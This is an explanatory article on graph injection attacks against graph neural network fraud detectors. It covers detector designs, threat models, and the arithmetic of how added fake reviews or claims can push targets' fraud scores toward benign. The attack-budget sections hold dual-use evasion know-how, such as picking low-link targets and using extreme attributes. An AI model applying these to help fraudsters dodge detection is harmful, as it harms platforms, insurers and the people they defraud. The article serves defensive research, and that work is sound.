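# Graph injection attacks on graph neural network fraud detectors

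## How a graph neural network flags fraud

In a graph injection attack, an attacker adds new nodes to a graph so that a machine-learning model misclassifies certain existing nodes. The model classifies each node, such as an account on a social network, partly by what it links to. The attacker chooses the new nodes' attributes and links but leaves the existing nodes and links unchanged. Against a fraud detector, the attacker's aim is to get their own existing fake reviews or false insurance claims labeled benign. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) simulated such attacks on detectors of spam reviews, fake news and medical insurance fraud in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*. As far as they knew, nobody had previously studied how this class of detector holds up under attack.

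The detectors are graph neural networks (GNNs), models that classify a node from its own attributes and those of the nodes linked to it. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls them the default class of model for data with relational structure. They suit fraud detection because a fraudster can fairly easily make a single record look legitimate but has more trouble disguising the records and links around it.

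### A fake review and its neighbours

A fake five-star review of a restaurant may pass for a real one when read alone. In *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) built a graph from YelpChi, a collection of Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants. Each review is a node with 32 handcrafted numerical attributes. An edge joins two reviews by the same user, or two reviews of the same product that give the same star rating or appeared in the same month. These edges provide evidence that the text lacks, such as the account's other reviews or a burst of five-star ratings within a few weeks.

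Each node also has a label, fraud or benign. In YelpChi, the labels come from Yelp's filter. Reviews that Yelp filtered out count as spam, and reviews it recommended count as legitimate. A detector trained on this graph learns to reproduce the filter's labels, including any mistakes. During training, the model has the labels of only some of the nodes, typically 40% in experiments on YelpChi, and it then predicts the rest.

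### One round of message passing

A GNN starts from each node's attributes and repeatedly mixes in those of its neighbours, a process known as message passing. In a simplified form of the formula that Dou and colleagues use, one round (or layer) is

$$h_v^{(l)} = \sigma\left(h_v^{(l-1)} \oplus \mathrm{AGG}\left(\{h_u^{(l-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector that represents node $v$ after round $l$, $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's attributes, and $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours. The aggregation step, AGG, combines the neighbours' representations into one vector. The sign $\oplus$ means adding that vector to the node's own or joining the two end to end, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The formula omits the trained weights that multiply these vectors, for readability. After two rounds, a review's representation contains information from its neighbours'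 neighbours. A small classifier then turns the last representation into a benign score and a fraud score, and the label is whichever has the higher score.

The network applies the same update, with the same weights, to every node. Bahi notes that this allows one trained model to work on graphs of any size. A platform can therefore score a review that arrived after training, but the model also includes an attacker's added node in the aggregation like any other.

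Ordinary GNNs differ mainly in how they weight the neighbours. A graph convolutional network (GCN) treats the node $v$ as one of its own neighbours and takes a weighted sum. Each neighbour $u$ gets the weight $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d$ is a node's number of links, so a neighbour with thousands of links counts for little. GraphSAGE, in its usual form, takes a plain mean over all the neighbours or a random sample of them, and keeps the node's own vector separate. A graph attention network (GAT) computes each neighbour's weight from the representations of the two nodes, so training determines which kinds of neighbour count.

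Averaging can hide a fraud node whose neighbours are mostly benign. *Pick and Choose* (Liu, Ao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a fraud node that has six neighbours, only one of them fraudulent. Suppose that each node has a single attribute, a suspicion score of 0.9 for fraud and 0.1 for benign, and that all nodes have the same number of links. The GCN averages over the node and its six neighbours, which gives 0.33 for the fraud node and 0.21 for a benign node with the same neighbours. One round of averaging has reduced the gap between them from 0.8 to about 0.11. GraphSAGE averages only the neighbours, which gives 0.23 for both nodes, but it also keeps each node's original score. A GAT could in principle learn to give the fraudulent neighbour more weight, provided its training data contain enough fraud.

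### Camouflage and rarity

Averaging over neighbours helps when linked nodes tend to share a label, a tendency called homophily. Many graphs have it; for example, scientific papers mostly cite papers on the same subject. Fraud graphs often show the opposite tendency, heterophily. *Revisiting Graph-Based Fraud Detection in Sight of Heterophily and Spectrum* (2023) describes an ordinary GNN as a low-pass filter, like an audio filter that removes high notes. The GNN smooths away sharp differences between neighbours, but in a fraud graph those differences may be what distinguishes a fraud node.

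Fraudsters deliberately make themselves harder for a GNN to detect. Dou and colleagues describe relation camouflage, in which fraudsters connect themselves to many benign entities by posting regular reviews or linking to reputable users, and feature camouflage, in which they make their attributes look benign, for example with machine-written review text. Liu and colleagues add that links between fraudsters can also be missing. In finance, fraudsters avoid trading with one another so that the platform does not catch them together, which leaves the GNN no edge for passing evidence about one fraudster to another.

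In the Yelp graph, attributes do little to distinguish good neighbours from bad. Dou and colleagues measured an average attribute similarity of 0.83 and a label agreement of 0.90 between reviews by the same user. Between reviews of the same product in the same month, attribute similarity was almost as high, at 0.79, but label agreement was only 0.05.

It is less clear how much of that collapse is due to camouflage. *Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.18 for the same relation in the same data, rather than 0.05. Neither number can plausibly be a share of all edges, since benign reviews are so common that about three quarters of randomly drawn edges would join two reviews with the same label. Both presumably measure the share of fake reviews' neighbours that are also fake. Fake reviews make up 14.5% of YelpChi,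 so that share would be about 14.5% if neighbours were drawn at random. A figure of 0.18 is slightly above chance and can be explained without camouflage, whereas 0.05 would mean that fake reviews are linked to each other less often than chance predicts. The rarity of fake reviews can thus produce much of the heterophily, which harms a GNN that averages neighbours indiscriminately, whatever the cause.

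The rarity of fraud causes a separate problem in training. A model that labels every Yelp review benign is right 85.5% of the time, and training can produce such a model. Liu and colleagues found that this happened with GraphSAGE. Its score, the geometric mean of the share of fraud caught and the share of benign nodes passed, was zero. Lowering the threshold for calling a review fraudulent to 0.2 raised the score only to 0.26. Fraud was even rarer in the two Alibaba datasets of credit users that they also tested, which had 118 and 142 ordinary users for every defaulter.

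### CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA

Researchers have built specialised fraud detectors to cope with these conditions. CARE-GNN, the detector of Dou and colleagues, discards dissimilar neighbours before it aggregates. Similarity of raw attributes would be a poor guide, since camouflage works on precisely those. So a small neural network first guesses each node's label from the node's own representation, and the similarity of two nodes is

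$$S(v,u) = 1 - \left|\tanh(\mathrm{MLP}(h_v)) - \tanh(\mathrm{MLP}(h_u))\right|$$

where MLP is the small network and tanh squeezes its output into the range from −1 to 1. The labelled nodes train this network directly, alongside the main model, so that the selection is useful from the first batches on.

For each node, and separately for each relation, CARE-GNN ranks the neighbours by similarity and keeps the top fraction $p$. A simple reinforcement-learning rule sets $p$, starting at 0.5. After each pass through the training data, the rule raises $p$ by 0.02 if the average distance to the selected neighbours has not increased, and lowers it by 0.02 if it has, until $p$ only oscillates. The rule uses only the distances around fraud nodes, because missing a fraudster does more harm than suspecting an honest user. The detector then averages the remaining neighbours' vectors within each relation,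 multiplies each average by that relation's $p$, and adds the results to the node's own vector. The neighbour selection is vulnerable in the first layer, where the detector guesses whether a node is fraudulent from its attributes alone. A well-disguised fraud node can therefore pass as benign and keep benign-looking neighbours.

PC-GNN, short for "pick and choose", starts from the rarity of fraud. Liu and colleagues do not train it on the whole graph at once. They pick nodes for each round of training with probability

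$$P(v) \propto \frac{\lVert \hat{A}(:,v) \rVert}{\mathrm{LF}(C(v))}$$

The numerator is the size of $v$'s column in the table of links, after the entries are scaled by how many links each node has. The denominator is the frequency of $v$'s label. Fraud labels are rare, so fraud nodes have a small denominator and are sampled far more often than their share of the nodes. The model therefore trains on a roughly balanced sample.

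PC-GNN then chooses each node's neighbours using a learned distance much like CARE-GNN's. It drops the more distant half of every node's neighbours. If a node is known to be fraudulent, PC-GNN also adds other known fraud nodes that are close by this distance, even where the graph has no edge between them. This makes up for the links that fraudsters avoid, but it cannot help with nodes whose labels the detector has yet to work out. PC-GNN then averages the chosen neighbours in each relation and concatenates the averages with the node's own vector.

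Most of the benefit seems to come from the picking. Performance is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn fraud node gets a higher fraud score than a randomly drawn benign one. Random guessing scores 0.5. When Liu and colleagues trained plain GraphSAGE on balanced picks, its AUC on YelpChi rose from 0.54 to 0.78. The full PC-GNN, which also chooses neighbours, reached 0.80.

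GAGA, the detector of Wang and colleagues, keeps all the neighbours but does not average known fraud together with known benign nodes. It sorts a node's neighbours into known fraud, known benign and unknown, and repeats this for every relation and every distance, so that direct neighbours stay apart from nodes two steps away. Each group $V_i$ gets its own vector,

$$h_i = \frac{1}{|V_i|^{\alpha}} \sum_{u \in V_i} x_u$$

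with $x_u$ for the attributes of neighbour $u$ and a constant $\alpha$ (at $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary mean). An empty group gets zeros. GAGA hides the label of the node in question, since the model could otherwise read off the answer. With three relations and two steps, the procedure yields 21 vectors per node, counting one copy of the node's own attributes for each relation. Learned codes mark the distance, relation and group of every vector. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, then weighs the vectors against each other, and a last classifier computes the probability of fraud.

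GAGA therefore uses known labels as input when it runs, whereas CARE-GNN uses them only in training. GAGA's advantage shrinks as labels become scarce, because nearly every neighbour then falls into the unknown group and the method comes close to ordinary aggregation. On YelpChi, its AUC was 0.94 when Wang and colleagues trained it with labels for 40% of the reviews, 0.88 with 10% and 0.70 with 1%. A node that joins the graph after training also goes into the unknown group, because it has no label.

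### How much the specialised detectors gain

Dou and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues each report that their own detector has a higher AUC than the earlier ones. The ranking on YelpChi is less clear when their results are compared with those of Choi and colleagues, who had no detector of their own to promote. All four groups trained on 40% of the reviews.

| AUC on YelpChi | Dou and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
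|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| GAT | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| PC-GNN | – | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| GAGA | – | – | 0.94 | 0.90 |

GCN does badly on every graph, as expected of a model that blends a node into its neighbourhood. GraphSAGE's results range from close to random guessing to better than both CARE-GNN and PC-GNN. Choi and colleagues, who trained all their models with a loss function that gives extra weight to the rare label, also found GraphSAGE ahead of those two on their other graphs. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ in other ways, such as Liu and colleagues' use of 100 attributes per review. Still, a good part of the published advantage of CARE-GNN and PC-GNN over ordinary GNNs probably reflects how carefully each group handled the rare label in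 the models it compared against. GAGA's lead looks more reliable, though it only matched GraphSAGE on the insurance data. All these figures are for graphs that have not been attacked.

Several newer detectors replace the averaging with filters that can preserve sharp differences between neighbours. BWGNN (2022) and SplitGNN (2023) do this using the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the entire graph. Choi and colleagues left both out of their experiments because detectors of this design have trouble with nodes added after training. They left out DGA-GNN (2024) for a similar reason, since it groups nodes by predictions it made during training. Whether such detectors would resist injected nodes is therefore an open question. They would also be awkward to run on a platform where new reviews arrive every minute.

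Newer work has not made the older designs obsolete. Bahi's survey of June 2026 still includes neighbour filtering as its algorithm for fraud detection, and reports that heterophily weakens the same models in almost every field where they are applied. It also reports that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed, so the table above may not reflect what platforms and insurers use.

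### The YelpChi, GossipCop-S and LifeIns graphs

Choi and colleagues simulated fraud gangs attacking detectors on three graphs, which differ a lot in what a link means.

| Graph | A node is | An edge means | Nodes | Fraud nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | a hotel or restaurant review | same user; or same product and star rating; or same product and month | 45,900 | 6,656 (14.5%) | 3,846,910 |
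| GossipCop-S | a news article | several of the same users tweeted both articles | 16,488 | 3,898 (23.6%) | 3,865,058 |
| LifeIns | a medical insurance claim | a relationship that insurance experts defined | 122,792 | 1,264 (1.0%) | 912,833 |

Their version of YelpChi is slightly smaller than the original graph of 45,954 reviews because they kept only the largest connected part. They also merged the three relations into one set of edges, as earlier studies of attacks on graphs had done. This puts the detectors at a disadvantage. Edges between reviews by the same user, which have 90% label agreement, make up only about 1.3% of the total, and once merged they are hard to distinguish from the millions of edges that provide little information about fraud. CARE-GNN and GAGA are both designed to treat relations separately, which doesn't help in a graph with a single relation.

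GossipCop-S comes from GossipCop, a collection of news articles and the Twitter activity around them. Each node is an article described by 768 continuous numbers, and the fraud nodes are the fake articles. Linking every pair of articles that the same user had tweeted would have made the graph too dense to manage, so Choi and colleagues kept the strongest 5% of the links, plus enough others to keep the graph connected. The graph is still dense, with an average of about 470 links per article, compared with 168 per review in YelpChi and 15 per claim in LifeIns.

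LifeIns contains real claims from an anonymous insurance company. Its 1,611 attributes are discrete, whereas those of the other graphs are continuous. About 1% of its claims are fraudulent, the lowest share of the three graphs. LifeIns is also the hardest to assess from outside, because the company asked Choi and colleagues not to publish further details, including which relationships between claims the experts defined.

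## What the attacker knows, controls and wants

Suppose a gang has posted ten fake reviews of a restaurant and a detector flags nine of them. The gang leaves those ten alone and posts more reviews, choosing their attributes and links so that the detector will score the original ten as benign. Choi and colleagues define the attack formally. The original graph is $G = (V, E, X)$, with nodes $V$, edges $E$ and attribute vectors $X$. The attacker adds attack nodes $V_{\text{in}}$ with attributes $X_{\text{in}}$ and edges $E_{\text{in}}$, which produces a larger graph $G'$ with nodes $V' = V \cup V_{\text{in}}$. The new edges must satisfy

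$$E_{\text{in}} \subset (V' \times V') \setminus (V \times V)$$

The right-hand side contains every pair of nodes in the larger graph except pairs in which both nodes were in the original graph. Every new edge therefore has an attack node on at least one end. An attack node may link to a target, another existing node or another attack node, but the attacker cannot add or remove links between existing reviews.

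Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*, wrote the same rule as a table of links, with a 1 wherever two nodes are connected:

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & B^{\top} \\ B & C \end{pmatrix}$$

The block $A$ holds the links among the original nodes, $B$ those between attack nodes and original nodes, and $C$ those among the attack nodes. The attacker fills in $B$ and $C$ and leaves $A$ unchanged, but the attack still changes the surroundings of original nodes. When a target gains a neighbour, its aggregation step includes a new vector, and in a GCN the extra link also reduces the weight of each old neighbour.

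The attacker's objective is

$$\min_{G'} \sum_{t \in T} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}'_t = y_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |V_{\text{in}}| \le \Delta, \quad |E_{\text{in}}| \le \eta$$

where $T$ is the target set, $y_t$ is the true label of target $t$, and $\hat{y}'_t$ is the label that the detector gives it in the enlarged graph. The bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. In words, the attacker looks for the additions that leave the fewest targets correctly labelled, using at most $\Delta$ new nodes (the node budget) and $\eta$ new edges (the edge budget). All the targets are fraudulent, so this is the same as maximising the misclassification rate, the share of targets that the detector labels benign. If the detector flags only two of the ten reviews after the attack, the rate is 80%. One review had already slipped through, so the attack itself accounts for 70 of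 those percentage points.

The sum covers only the target set, so it doesn't change if the detector flags the attack nodes themselves as fraud or if an honest bystander's label changes. Only the two budgets limit the attacker in the formal problem. A real gang would presumably also worry about its attack nodes being flagged, since a flagged account can lead an investigator to the others.

### New records or altered ones

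The first attacks on graph neural networks altered existing records. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, introduced Nettack, which changes the links and attributes of nodes already in the graph so that a GCN misclassifies one target. They distinguished the target from the nodes the attacker can manipulate, and gave the example of a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the prediction for another. Nettack makes one change at a time, up to a budget, and allows only changes that roughly preserve statistical properties of the graph, such as the distribution of links per node.

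Wang, Cheng and colleagues objected that an attacker would have to log in as other users to do this, whereas anyone can register new accounts. They believed their paper was the first to attack a GCN by adding fake nodes. Their simplest method starts with blank attack nodes and repeatedly adds the one link and the one attribute that most increase the model's error, as estimated from the gradient (the rate at which the error changes with each possible link or attribute). On two small graphs of scientific papers, their attacks made the model assign nodes in a group of 100 to wrong classes chosen by the attacker, with a success rate of up to 78%. The restriction to new nodes has since become standard, and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) uses it to define a "node injection attack".

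For the restaurant gang, modification would mean breaking into honest customers' accounts to rewrite or delete their reviews, while injection means posting new ones. Injection is clearly easier, but the formal distinction between the two doesn't quite match the difference between easy and hard attacks. The gang can edit its own fake reviews without anyone else's password, yet such edits don't count as injection.

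Wang, Dou and colleagues studied another in-between case in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (2023). In their graph, users and news posts are nodes, and an edge means that a user shared a post. The attacker controls some existing accounts and has them share more posts. An account with a record of sharing real news can share the fake story, or an account that has already shared the fake story can share real news. Either way, the fake story becomes linked to real news through the accounts that shared both, and a GNN is more likely to classify it as real. They assume that the attacker cannot delete old shares, because the platform's database may keep them anyway.

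Both ends of such an edge were already in the graph, so adding it is formally modification. The gang needs only accounts it already controls, though these vary in price. Wang, Dou and colleagues modelled cheap bots that had shared one real news item, part-automated accounts that had shared more than ten, and expensive paid workers who had shared more than twenty.

The attack by Wang, Dou and colleagues on GNN fake-news detectors also narrows the claim by Choi and colleagues to be the first to study attacks on GNN-based fraud detectors. It came two years earlier, and Choi and colleagues count fake news as one of their three kinds of fraud. They cite the earlier attack as one on ordinary GNNs. Their claim is better founded for specialised detectors such as CARE-GNN and for targets grouped into gangs.

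### Before or after training

An attack can also differ in when it happens. In an evasion attack, the detector's weights $\theta$ are already fixed when the attack nodes arrive. In a poisoning attack, the detector trains on a graph that contains them:

$$\theta^*_{\text{evasion}} = \arg\min_\theta L(f_\theta, G) \qquad\qquad \theta^*_{\text{poisoning}} = \arg\min_\theta L(f_\theta, G')$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector and $L$ is its training error. Poisoning is harder to plan because each choice of attack node changes the weights that the attacker is trying to exploit. Evaluating each candidate attack exactly would require retraining the detector.

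Suppose an insurer trains its detector in January and a gang files extra claims in February. If the January model scores those claims, the gang has carried out an evasion attack. If the insurer then retrains in March with the claims in the graph, they become part of the training data, and the gang has carried out a poisoning attack, even if it didn't intend to.

The early injection methods were poisoning attacks. *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019; conference version 2020) presented NIPA, which tries to lower a classifier's accuracy on all the unlabelled nodes rather than on particular targets. A program trained by trial and error repeatedly picks an attack node, picks another node to link it to, and sets the attack node's label. Setting the label is difficult to transfer to fraud, because a gang can file a bogus claim but normally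 can't make the insurer record it as a confirmed honest one and train on it.

AFGSM, introduced by Wang, Luo and colleagues in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020), attacks one target at a time and scales to larger graphs. It replaces the GCN with a simplified version without nonlinear steps, $Z = \hat{A}^2 X W$, where $\hat{A}$ is the scaled table of links and $W$ the weights. An approximate formula then gives the best links and attributes for this version without a long search. The motivating example is credit scoring, where someone might raise their score by connecting to people with good credit. Wang, Luo and colleagues include retraining in their problem statement, so Choi and colleagues class AFGSM as poisoning, but *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists it as an evasion attack.

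Researchers disagree about whether evasion or poisoning is more realistic. Choi and colleagues chose evasion because they regard poisoning as expensive and difficult given the scale of training data. They also point out that NIPA and AFGSM need the victim to retrain on the attacked graph. Zügner and colleagues argued that poisoning is more realistic in the usual GNN setup, where the model trains on a graph that already contains the unlabelled nodes it will classify. They reasoned that the model will be retrained if the graph changes, so an attack that assumes fixed weights is unrealistic.

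Fraud detection seems to fall between these positions. A platform has to score new reviews before it can retrain on them, so an attack is evasion for a period that depends on the retraining schedule. An evasion experiment does not show whether the effect survives the next round of training. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, only the attack nodes are new to the detector. The target nodes and their links are in the graph during training, as usual, although the test targets are unlabeled.

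### Copies, queries and stand-ins

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the detector's architecture and weights. For example, a former employee who kept a copy of an insurer's model could compute exactly how each attribute and link of an attack node affects each target's fraud score, and could test the full attack before filing any claims.

A query-based attacker has no copy but can submit inputs to the real system and see the results. A gang might file claims and note which ones the insurer pays. This is slow, and each result reveals little, since a refusal may have come from a human reviewer or a rule unrelated to the GNN. Cluster Attack (2022), one of the methods Choi and colleagues use for comparison, was designed to learn from queries to the victim model. They considered such access infeasible in their scenario and ran a version that uses a surrogate's gradients instead.

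A surrogate-based attacker trains a stand-in for the detector, designs the attack against it, and relies on the attack also working on the real detector. The restaurant gang would collect reviews, find out which ones the platform has filtered, and train a GNN on this data. Attacks often carry over from one model to another. Zügner and colleagues reported that Nettack's changes, designed on a simplified GCN, also worked against other kinds of model. But an attack carries over only to the extent that the surrogate and the victim depend on the same features of the data, and the specialised detectors filter or group neighbours in ways that a plain GCN does not.

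### Fraud gangs as target sets

Earlier researchers who attacked several nodes at once mostly chose the targets at random. Choi and colleagues start instead from reports that fraudsters increasingly work in organised groups. They define a separate scenario for each graph, then sort the known fraud nodes into target sets, each representing one gang.

| Graph | Gang's activity | What an attack node is | Fraud nodes share a target set if | Target sets | Mean size in the test data |
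|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | posts fake reviews under different IDs | a review | the same user wrote them, or they concern the same product in the same month | 1,435 | 4.9 |
| GossipCop-S | spreads misinformation through fake accounts | a news article | the same user tweeted them | 2,438 | 11.6 |
| LifeIns | colludes with doctors or insurance agents to get fake diagnoses | a claim | the insurer's experts judged that they belong together | 380 | 5.5 |

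For fake news, the attack scenario and the graph do not match well. Choi and colleagues describe a gang with many fake accounts, which would naturally add accounts to the graph. But the nodes of GossipCop-S are articles, so an attack node is a newly published article. The graph of Wang, Dou and colleagues is closer to the scenario because its nodes are users.

The grouping rules for the two public graphs are also weak evidence of a gang. If a restaurant owner buys a fake five-star review in May and a competitor buys a fake one-star review of the same restaurant that month, the two reviews go into one target set. In GossipCop-S, anyone who tweeted several fake stories defines a set, and some of these people were probably ordinary readers who believed them. The sets overlap heavily. Those in the validation data are the smallest, with 8.4 articles on average. Even if all 2,438 sets were that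 small, they would have about 20,000 entries in total, drawn from only 3,898 fake articles, so the average fake article must belong to at least five sets. The sets in LifeIns have better support because claims investigators helped to draw them up, but outsiders cannot check them.

Still, an attacker can usually reach grouped targets with fewer links than random ones. Two fake reviews in a YelpChi target set generally have an edge between them, because the relations that define the sets also define edges. An attack node linked to one target is therefore two steps from all the others that share the same user or the same product and month. The ordinary GNNs in these experiments have two rounds of message passing, so the attack node's attributes reach all of those targets. Randomly chosen targets may be far apart, so the attacker would usually need a separate link to each.

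### How much a "black-box" attacker knows

Choi and colleagues describe their setting as a black-box evasion attack because the attacker has no direct access to the victim. But the attacker does have the whole original graph, some of the labels and a surrogate model. For GossipCop-S, the graph includes every article's attributes and all the links. The attacker must also have built the graph as the platform did, using the same rule for which links to keep.

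In one set of experiments, Choi and colleagues gave the attacker even more knowledge by using a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim. They trained every detector twice, from different random starting points, and used the first version as the surrogate and the second as the victim, so the attacker lacked little beyond the victim's exact weights. Wang, Dou and colleagues used the term "grey-box" for almost the same setting, in which the attacker sees the whole graph and knows the type of GNN but not its parameters. Choi and colleagues' second set of experiments fits the black-box label better because the surrogate is always a GCN, while the victims are CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA, though the attacker still sees the entire graph.

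Whether a fraudster could know this much depends on the platform. Wang, Dou and colleagues defend the assumption for social media, where posts and shares are public and an attacker can infer the attributes and labels. The assumption is reasonable for news and, to a lesser extent, for reviews, although the attacker would still have to guess which attributes the detector uses. It is much less plausible for medical insurance, because the claims and the relationships that count as edges in LifeIns are confidential. A corrupt doctor or agent might know a few hundred claims, but not all of them.

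Studying well-informed attackers is still useful because a defender wants to know the worst case. For this reason, Zügner and colleagues assume by default that the attacker knows all the data. They also tested Nettack with only part of the graph visible and found that it still worked. Choi and colleagues report no such test, so their results apply to a gang that can see the whole graph. "Surrogate-based, with full knowledge of the graph" would describe their setting more accurately than "black-box".

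### The detectors left out

Choi and colleagues excluded BWGNN and SplitGNN on the grounds that filters based on the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from all the links, cannot handle nodes added after training. The BWGNN paper does not support this reason. Tang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Graph Neural Networks for Anomaly Detection*, do use eigenvectors to explain what their filters are for, but they chose the filters so that nobody has to compute them. Each filter is a polynomial in the Laplacian $\mathcal{L}$:

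$$W_{p,q} = c_{p,q}\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}}{2}\right)^{p}\left(I - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{2}\right)^{q}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, $D$ holds each node's number of links and $c_{p,q}$ is a constant. Multiplying by $I - \mathcal{L}/2$ blends a node with its neighbours, much as a GCN does. Multiplying by $\mathcal{L}/2$ takes the difference between a node and its neighbours, which preserves the contrast that a GCN smooths away. On YelpChi, Tang and colleagues set $p + q = 2$, so BWGNN runs three filters side by side, each made of two such steps.

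None of this depends on which nodes were present in training. The filters have no trained parameters, and training sets only the weights of two ordinary neural networks, one applied to each node's attributes before the filters and one to the results afterwards. When a review joins the graph, the Laplacian gains a row and column, some entries for nearby nodes change, and the same multiplications still apply. Tang and colleagues also prove that a filter carries information no further than $p + q$ steps. An attack node would therefore affect BWGNN on YelpChi over the same distance as it affects a two-layer GCN. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of edges.

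*Transferability of Spectral Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) proves that a spectral filter has approximately the same effect on two different graphs if both are samples of the same underlying space. It calls the belief that such filters are tied to one graph a "common misconception". An injection attack is a less demanding case, since the graphs before and after it are almost identical.

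The exclusion may be better justified for SplitGNN and DGA-GNN. Choi and colleagues describe SplitGNN as using the same family of wavelets as BWGNN, which suggests that its filters could also process new nodes, but the rest of its design might not be able to. DGA-GNN can only group nodes that have a prediction from training, and an attack node has none.

Leaving out BWGNN matters because it was a strong competitor. With the three YelpChi relations merged, as in the attack experiments, Tang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.84 for BWGNN and 0.78 for GraphSAGE in the same tests. With the relations kept separate, BWGNN reached 0.91. The attack experiments could have included it as a victim model, and its sensitivity to differences between neighbours might make it react to injected nodes quite differently from a detector that averages or discards them. Its designers did not examine this either,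 and they assumed that all edges in the graph can be trusted.

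## How many nodes and edges may be added, and how far they move a fraud score

How far an attack node moves a target depends on the detector's aggregation step. Under mean aggregation, as in GraphSAGE, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a target has $d$ neighbours with an average value of $m$, and the attacker gives it one more neighbour with value $x$. The new average is

$$\frac{dm + x}{d + 1} = m + \frac{x - m}{d + 1}$$

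If a target has $d$ neighbours, adding one moves their average by a fraction $1/(d+1)$ of the distance to the new neighbour's value. With $b$ added neighbours of the same value, the fraction is $b/(d+b)$, the attack nodes' share of all the target's neighbours.

For example, let +1 stand for attributes that push the detector towards a fraud label and −1 for attributes that push it towards a benign one. If the original neighbours all have the value +1 and the attack nodes −1, the average after the attack is

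$$\frac{d - b}{d + b}$$

A target with four neighbours drops from 1 to 0.6 after one injection and to 0 after four. If it has 40 neighbours, four injections only bring it down to 0.82, and it takes 40 to reach 0. An isolated target has no neighbours to dilute the effect, so a single attack node puts its neighbour average at −1. (The +1 describes attributes, not labels. Most neighbours of a fake Yelp review are benign, but the detector may still have learned that surroundings of that kind go with fraud.)

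Whether the label flips depends on the detector's threshold. If the detector calls a node fraudulent when the average is above 0, the attacker needs 40 attack nodes for the target with 40 neighbours. If the threshold is 0.7, eight are enough. A fraud node that scores just above the threshold therefore takes far fewer attack nodes to hide than one that scores well above it. The target's own attributes also affect its score, and the attacker cannot change them, so the score is harder to move when the detector relies heavily on them.

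A single added edge can be enough to cause a misclassification in a sparse graph. Choi and colleagues tested their attack on PubMed, a graph of medical papers with about 4.5 edges per paper, using one attack node and one edge per target. A GCN's misclassification rate rose from 24% to 85%. Any wrong topic counted as a success, which makes the task easier than changing a fraud label to a benign one.

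### Link counts, extreme attributes and indirect influence

In a GCN, the effect also depends on how many links the attack node has. Suppose a target has four neighbours with four links each, and every node has the value +1. Counting its link to itself, each of these nodes has five links, so the target's weighted sum is 1. If an attack node with value −1 links only to the target, its weight is $1/\sqrt{2 \cdot 6} = 0.29$, compared with 0.18 for each old neighbour, and the sum falls to 0.61. If the attack node has 84 links, its weight is only 0.04 and the sum falls to 0.85. Most of that smaller drop occurs because the target's extra link reduces the weights of its old neighbours and its link to itself.

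An attack node with many edges reaches more targets but has less effect on each. Its total influence grows roughly with the square root of its number of edges, so an attacker with a fixed number of edges would do better to spread them over many nodes. Under mean aggregation, the attack node's own edge count does not change its effect on each target.

Kohli and Sikdar (2026) show in *PEANUT* how much this scaling by link counts protects a model. They added two nodes to Cora, a small graph of scientific papers, and measured the accuracy of a simplified GCN. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points when the model scaled the new links in the usual way, but by 59 points when the attacker could write its own weights directly into the scaled table. A fraudster can't do this, because the platform calculates the weights.

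Both kinds of aggregation make targets with few links easier to move, and some attacks select for this. *TDGIA*, by Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), ranks possible targets by the score

$$\lambda_v = \frac{0.9}{\sqrt{d_v D}} + \frac{0.1}{d_v}$$

where $d_v$ is the number of links of target $v$ and $D$ is the largest number allowed to an attack node. The first term is the weight of a new neighbour in a GCN and the second its weight in a mean. With $D = 100$, a node with four links scores about four times as high as one with 40. The method also takes into account how confidently a surrogate model labels each node. In tests on citation data, choosing links this way almost doubled the loss of accuracy compared with simpler ways of placing them.

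Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) provide some further evidence in *GANI*, where an attack that searches for the links that cause the most errors also favours nodes with few links. But part of this preference is built in, because the attack breaks ties by how much a link lowers the share of same-label neighbours, and that share falls furthest for nodes with few links.

Extreme attributes can make up for a small number of attack nodes. If each attack node has the value $-K$ instead of −1, the average becomes $(d - Kb)/(d + b)$. With $K = 10$, four attack nodes are enough to bring the average down to 0 for a target with 40 neighbours. Researchers therefore limit the attributes as well. Zou and colleagues keep attack nodes' attributes between −1 and 1 on a graph whose real attributes run from −1.74 to 1.63.

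Choi and colleagues allow each continuous attribute of an attack node to take any value between the lowest and highest in the original graph. On LifeIns, where attributes are discrete, an attack node has as many non-zero attributes as the average claim. The rule for continuous attributes is loose because it lets an attack node take an extreme value on every attribute at once, even if no real record does.

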